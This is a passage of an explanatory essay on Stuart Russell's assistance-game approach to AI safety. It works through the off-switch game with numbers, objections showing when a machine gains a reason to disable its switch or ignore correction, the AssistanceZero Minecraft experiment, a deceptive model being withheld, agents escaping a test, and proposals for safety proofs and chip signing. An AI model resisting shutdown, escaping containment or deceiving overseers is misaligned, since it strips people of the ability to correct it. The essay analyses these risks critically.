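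So a machine that assumes people always do what is best for the task will misread someone who is trying to show it something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best strategies need only the current state and the machine's beliefs about *θ*, not the whole history of the game. That makes the problem exponentially easier, though still very hard.

### The off switch in numbers

The parcel-sorting machine had a reason to disable its off switch because being switched off meant sorting fewer parcels. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyzed a machine that acts for a person's benefit without knowing for certain what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or say what it plans to do and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty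 as a draw by Nature whose result only the person knows.

Suppose a household machine is deciding whether to book a holiday that nobody can cancel. The booking has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person will stop the booking if it is a bad one.

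The machine does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone, which gains it 4. It needs no separate instruction to obey, because it can infer from being switched off that the booking would have been a mistake. If lightning cut the power half the time, regardless of what the holiday was like, waiting would be worth only 2, and the machine would have a reason to protect itself against lightning.

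If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. But the gain shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If the booking has a probability *p* of being good, acting is worth 30*p* − 20 and waiting is worth 10*p*. Once *p* is high enough that acting is better than switching off, the gain from waiting is 20(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 1.

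People also make mistakes. Suppose the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, blocking a good booking or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20, or 8 − 12*e*. Waiting is better than acting, which is worth 4, only if *e* is below one third.

| Chance the booking is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
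|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A machine that is 99% sure will ignore anyone who is wrong more than one time in 50. Sometimes that is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Their model assumes less harmful human errors than the one in the table, since the person in it mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake.

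The machine's uncertainty has to match the evidence. An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but designers can't solve that problem by keeping it permanently unsure, because an underconfident machine isn't much use. If they programmed it to doubt a booking despite good evidence that the booking was fine, it would constantly bother its owner and get less done. The loss grows with the number of options the machine has to choose from.

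### When the machine has learned enough

The case in the bottom row of the table is also the best-known objection to Russell's design. Yudkowsky calls it the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing new from their attempts to switch it off, so it has no more reason to allow them than the parcel sorter had.

Russell replied on The Diary Of A CEO that the machine would probably always be somewhat uncertain about what we want. His other reply is that if it did know our preferences perfectly, ignoring the switch would do us no harm, because it would only do what we wanted.

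The second reply works for a machine that is certain and right, but one that is certain and wrong behaves the same way when someone reaches for the switch, so people couldn't tell which one they had until it was too late. The first reply is better, but a little uncertainty may not be enough. The machine must also expect people to judge better than it could by other means. Suppose the owner errs 20% of the time, so that waiting is worth 5.6. If the machine could disable the switch, study her past holidays and reach its own decision with only a 10% error rate, that would be worth 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The person is the machine's only source of information in their game, but a superintelligence would have many others.

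People may also know less than the machine about what it is doing. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. The machine's best strategy then sometimes involves avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational.

### When the machine has people wrong

The theorem assumes that the machine has a correct model of the person. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that if programmers make an error in specifying the preferences the person might have, the machine can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command.

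Suppose the hospital whose scheduling software did away with conversation replaces that software with a machine that is uncertain what doctors care about. Its designers include the number of patients, short queues and finishing on time as possibilities, but forget talking to patients. When a doctor tries to switch the machine off, it can't conclude that talking matters, because it gave that possibility a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. The best remaining explanation may be that the doctor has made a mistake.

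So the Midas problem comes back in a milder form. Designers no longer have to write down exactly what people want, but they do have to include it among the possibilities and specify how people's behaviour reveals it. This is an improvement, because it is easier to make a list that contains the right answer than to pick the answer out. Carey's advice was to look for machines that would shut down even if most of their design were faulty, as long as one small, carefully checked part worked. That seems wise whatever one thinks of assistance games, and it is compatible with Russell's approach.

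### When people disagree or change

The game has only one person, whose preferences never change. With more people, an attempt to switch the machine off is weaker evidence that its plan is bad. For example, a machine might plan a road that is worth +1 to each of 99 villagers and −50 to the one whose house is in the way, for a total of +49. The machine already expects the homeowner to try to switch it off, so it learns nothing from the attempt and has no reason to stop. If it served only the homeowner, the other 99 would lose their road.

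In *Human Compatible*, Russell rejects machines that are loyal only to their owners, since they would help their owners harm everyone else. He leans towards giving everybody's preferences equal weight, but admits that this has awkward results. A household robot might leave its owner to cook her own dinner because people in Somalia needed it more, and few customers would buy a robot like that. Mathematics can be used to add up preferences once somebody has decided how to compare them, but it doesn't determine who should decide. Until a public body does, the designers do, which leaves the choice to a few people at a few companies.

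People's preferences can change, which creates another problem. Russell mentioned stories in which robots that only want to help give unhappy people a small brain operation that makes them happy. A machine that scores well when people get what they want can also score well by changing their preferences to match what they already get. Treating preferences as fixed from the start rules out the operation, but it also leaves out the ordinary changes that come with growing up. A child who hates piano practice may become an adult who is grateful for it or one who still resents it, and the original game can't represent either outcome.

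### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, critics made the simpler complaint that nobody could get the method to work on large problems. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning (2018)* calls the mathematical problem behind these games a useful theoretical tool but says exact solutions are hard to find in practice. Researchers mostly studied tiny grids with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

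*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) takes on a much bigger problem. A person in a world based on the video game Minecraft builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The machine helps but isn't told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

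A standard learning method, PPO, failed badly. It had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help at once, from a score that also depended on the person's own moves. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the score was that touching a block usually lost a point, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. One network predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn points. A search procedure like the one in AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, then uses those predictions to plan.

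The team tested both methods with a simulated person, on 1,000 rounds with houses that had not appeared in training.

| Who was building | Share of the house finished | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the machine built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| With the best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

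With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did 21% less work and more of the house got built. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the machine nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant, and considerably more helpful than a machine trained by a method like the early stages of chatbot training. In one case the machine built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. The machine treated the correction as information about what the player wanted, which is the behaviour Russell hopes for.

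The result counters the complaint that assistance games can't scale beyond toy problems, but a preference for a Minecraft house is unusually easy to serve. During training, a program had the design of the finished house and could score every block. No program can score progress towards a good life, or even a good holiday, in this way. The study also didn't test whether the machine would let somebody switch it off when it had a strong reason not to.

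Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games to replace the stage of chatbot training that rewards answers people like. That stage can reward lying, and it gives a model little reason to ask what the person meant. In an assistance game, a false claim of success gets no reward, because the reward depends on what the person really wanted. But the model's trainers still have to work out that reward. Programming may be the best place to start, since the goal can be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

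### Whether today's models need replacing

Russell's case for a new design is weaker if the existing one already works. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, or those of a typical person. But he was still very worried about future models, and he wrote this ten months before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for being deceptive.

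Russell said of that decision, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same conversation, InternetUA reported, he said that perfect alignment is unattainable, and the off-switch game gives that remark a precise meaning. A machine whose makers believe they have aligned it perfectly belongs in the bottom row of the table, where it has nothing to gain from deferring to humans. Russell wants a machine that stays in a higher row because it takes into account that it could be wrong.

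Russell and Hubinger may disagree less than they seem to. A language model that asks before doing something drastic and accepts correction behaves as a machine in an assistance game should, even if it learned to do so by imitation. Russell would object that nobody can say why it behaves that way, or whether it will keep doing so when it is much more capable.

### Proof before release

Russell wants governments to require developers to answer that objection before they sell a model. He calls a rule effective if complying with it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. For extinction or loss of control, developers would have to prove by mathematical analysis, as nuclear plant operators do, that the risk is below his limit of one in 100 million per year.

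For AI, it is hard even to say what needs proving. In January 2026 Russell pointed out that safety is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane, which shouldn't touch the ground unless you want it to. A general AI system can do harm in countless ways. He therefore also wants to ban particular acts, as he proposed in London in 2023. He now calls these bans "behavioural red lines", and his examples included pretending to be human and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

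*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with Yoshua Bengio and many others, divides a proof of safety into three parts. Developers need a mathematical model of the part of the world the system affects, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will have only those effects.

The verifier once looked like the hopeless part because the networks are so large, but it has looked less hopeless since the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem prover still needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody can define mathematically which of all possible texts, in any language, would help a terrorist make a weapon. Nor does anyone have a reliable mathematical model of how millions of readers would react to what a chatbot tells them. A full proof of safety is therefore out of reach for today's models, and faster mathematics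 alone won't change that.

Assistance games don't fill the gap by themselves. The off-switch theorem assumes an ideal player with correct beliefs. AssistanceZero combines a trained network with a search procedure, and nobody has proved that it plays ideally. Russell told Bartlett that his team can solve the mathematical problem "at least under idealized circumstances".

Narrower proofs are already possible. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. A developer could prove that an AI system's container allows it to reach the internet only through listed routes, whatever the system does. Such a proof would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test. It wouldn't stop a system from persuading a person to let it out, and it is less useful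 for agents that need internet access. But a regulator could ask for such proofs now, without waiting for a definition of human preferences.

### Chips that check the software

Certification doesn't stop people who ignore it. According to Whitworth, Russell thinks the most promising way to prevent unsafe systems is to build AI chips that can check whether software is safe to run, though he expects this to be difficult.

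Such a chip would run a program only if the developer supplied a proof of safety with it and the proof held up. Checking a proof is quick and mechanical, even though finding one can take years. Computer scientists have studied this idea, called proof-carrying code, since the 1990s. It works well for modest properties, such as a guarantee that a program won't touch another program's memory. For AI it has the same difficulty as certification, because nobody can write the proof.

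A weaker version could come sooner. Games consoles run only discs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, and AI chips could similarly run only models signed by a regulator. The signature would show only that somebody had approved the model, but requiring it could stop people from running unapproved open-weight models.

The lock would have to withstand attacks from the chip's owners, who would have plenty of time to try. Owners of games consoles regularly attack the locks on their own machines. The chip lock wouldn't affect the enormous number of chips already in data centres, or chips from a country that declined to join. Whoever held the signing key could also decide what software everyone else was allowed to run, so someone who objects to six people choosing the future of AI should want the keyholder to be highly accountable.

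### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

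Besides Russell, the first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei and Musk didn't sign. Russell told Whitworth that investors wouldn't tolerate anyone who had second thoughts, and said of Musk, "He's in the race."

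Russell denies that the statement demands a ban. When Bartlett called it one on the podcast, Russell answered only "Sort of", and he later said he would rather ask companies to prove their systems safe, "so we're not banning anything". He mentioned only the scientific condition in that conversation, but in January 2026 he gave both conditions and again said that the statement was not meant to demand a ban.

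The text does include the word "prohibition", so Bartlett's description was fair. Russell argues that the conditions matter. No company may sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and works, and nobody calls this a ban on medicine. But a drug company knows which trials it has to run and who will judge them. The statement doesn't name a test or a judge, and scientists have disagreed about the danger for years. If the conditions can't be met, the prohibition will be permanent in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect roughly that, while Russell thinks his approach can work, though it is difficult.

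In a March 2023 letter, Russell and others had asked only for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. He told Bartlett that everyone had scoffed, yet nobody released a more powerful system in the next six months. "Coincidence? You be the judge," he said. It probably was a coincidence, at least at OpenAI, because Altman criticized the letter that April and said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

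### The button

On The Diary Of A CEO, Bartlett asked Russell about an imaginary button that would stop all progress in AI, immediately and forever. Russell's answers changed as Bartlett changed the question.

Russell first answered "perhaps, yeah", if the choice was to press the button now or be too late, because he wasn't very optimistic about where things were heading. When Bartlett repeated that the button would close every AI company in the world for good, Russell didn't say yes or no. He said AI could instead be developed as tools for science and the economy, not as replacements for people.

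Bartlett said the question forced him to think in probabilities, and Russell said that was why he was reluctant to answer. Russell said estimating the odds of doom makes sense for aliens in a bar betting on the human race, but people's own actions affect the result. Bartlett then asked whether all the benefits would be worth even a 1% chance of extinction, and Russell said, "I would argue, no."

Russell himself brought up a 50-year pause and said he would press a button for it, because it would give people time to meet his two conditions for AGI, guaranteed safety and a plan for flourishing alongside it. When Bartlett returned to the permanent button, Russell said, "Not yet." He thought there was still a decent chance of averting disaster. "Ask me again in a year," he added, and he might say that people needed to press it.

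Bartlett took that option away. If Russell didn't press the button now, nobody ever would. Russell said he was "on the fence a bit" but would probably press it, because it would be so hard to get the United States to regulate. He was convinced that the companies would never develop safe AGI unless a government forced them to.

Russell can answer both "not yet" and "probably" without changing his beliefs. Suppose letting AI continue is worth +10 if it goes well and −20 if it goes badly, and he thinks it has a 60% chance of going well. If he must decide now and permanently, continuing is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and pressing the button is worth 0, so he should press it. If he can wait a year, learn how things are going and press only if they are going badly, waiting is worth 6. The uncertain machine leaves its off switch working for the same reason. In practice, waiting is worth less than 6, because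 he wouldn't learn everything in a year and the disaster might come before the year was over.

His answer about the 1% risk is harder to reconcile with the rest of his position. If no benefit justifies even that much risk, he should press the button at once unless he trusts himself to press it in time later. The 50-year pause avoids this problem because it removes the immediate danger without giving up the benefits permanently. That is probably why he proposed it, but Bartlett hadn't offered that choice.

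The year Russell asked for ended on 4 December 2026. By then Congress had three proposals that would let officials block a dangerous model, though none had become law. The proposals were still more than he had expected from Washington when he said he would probably press the button.
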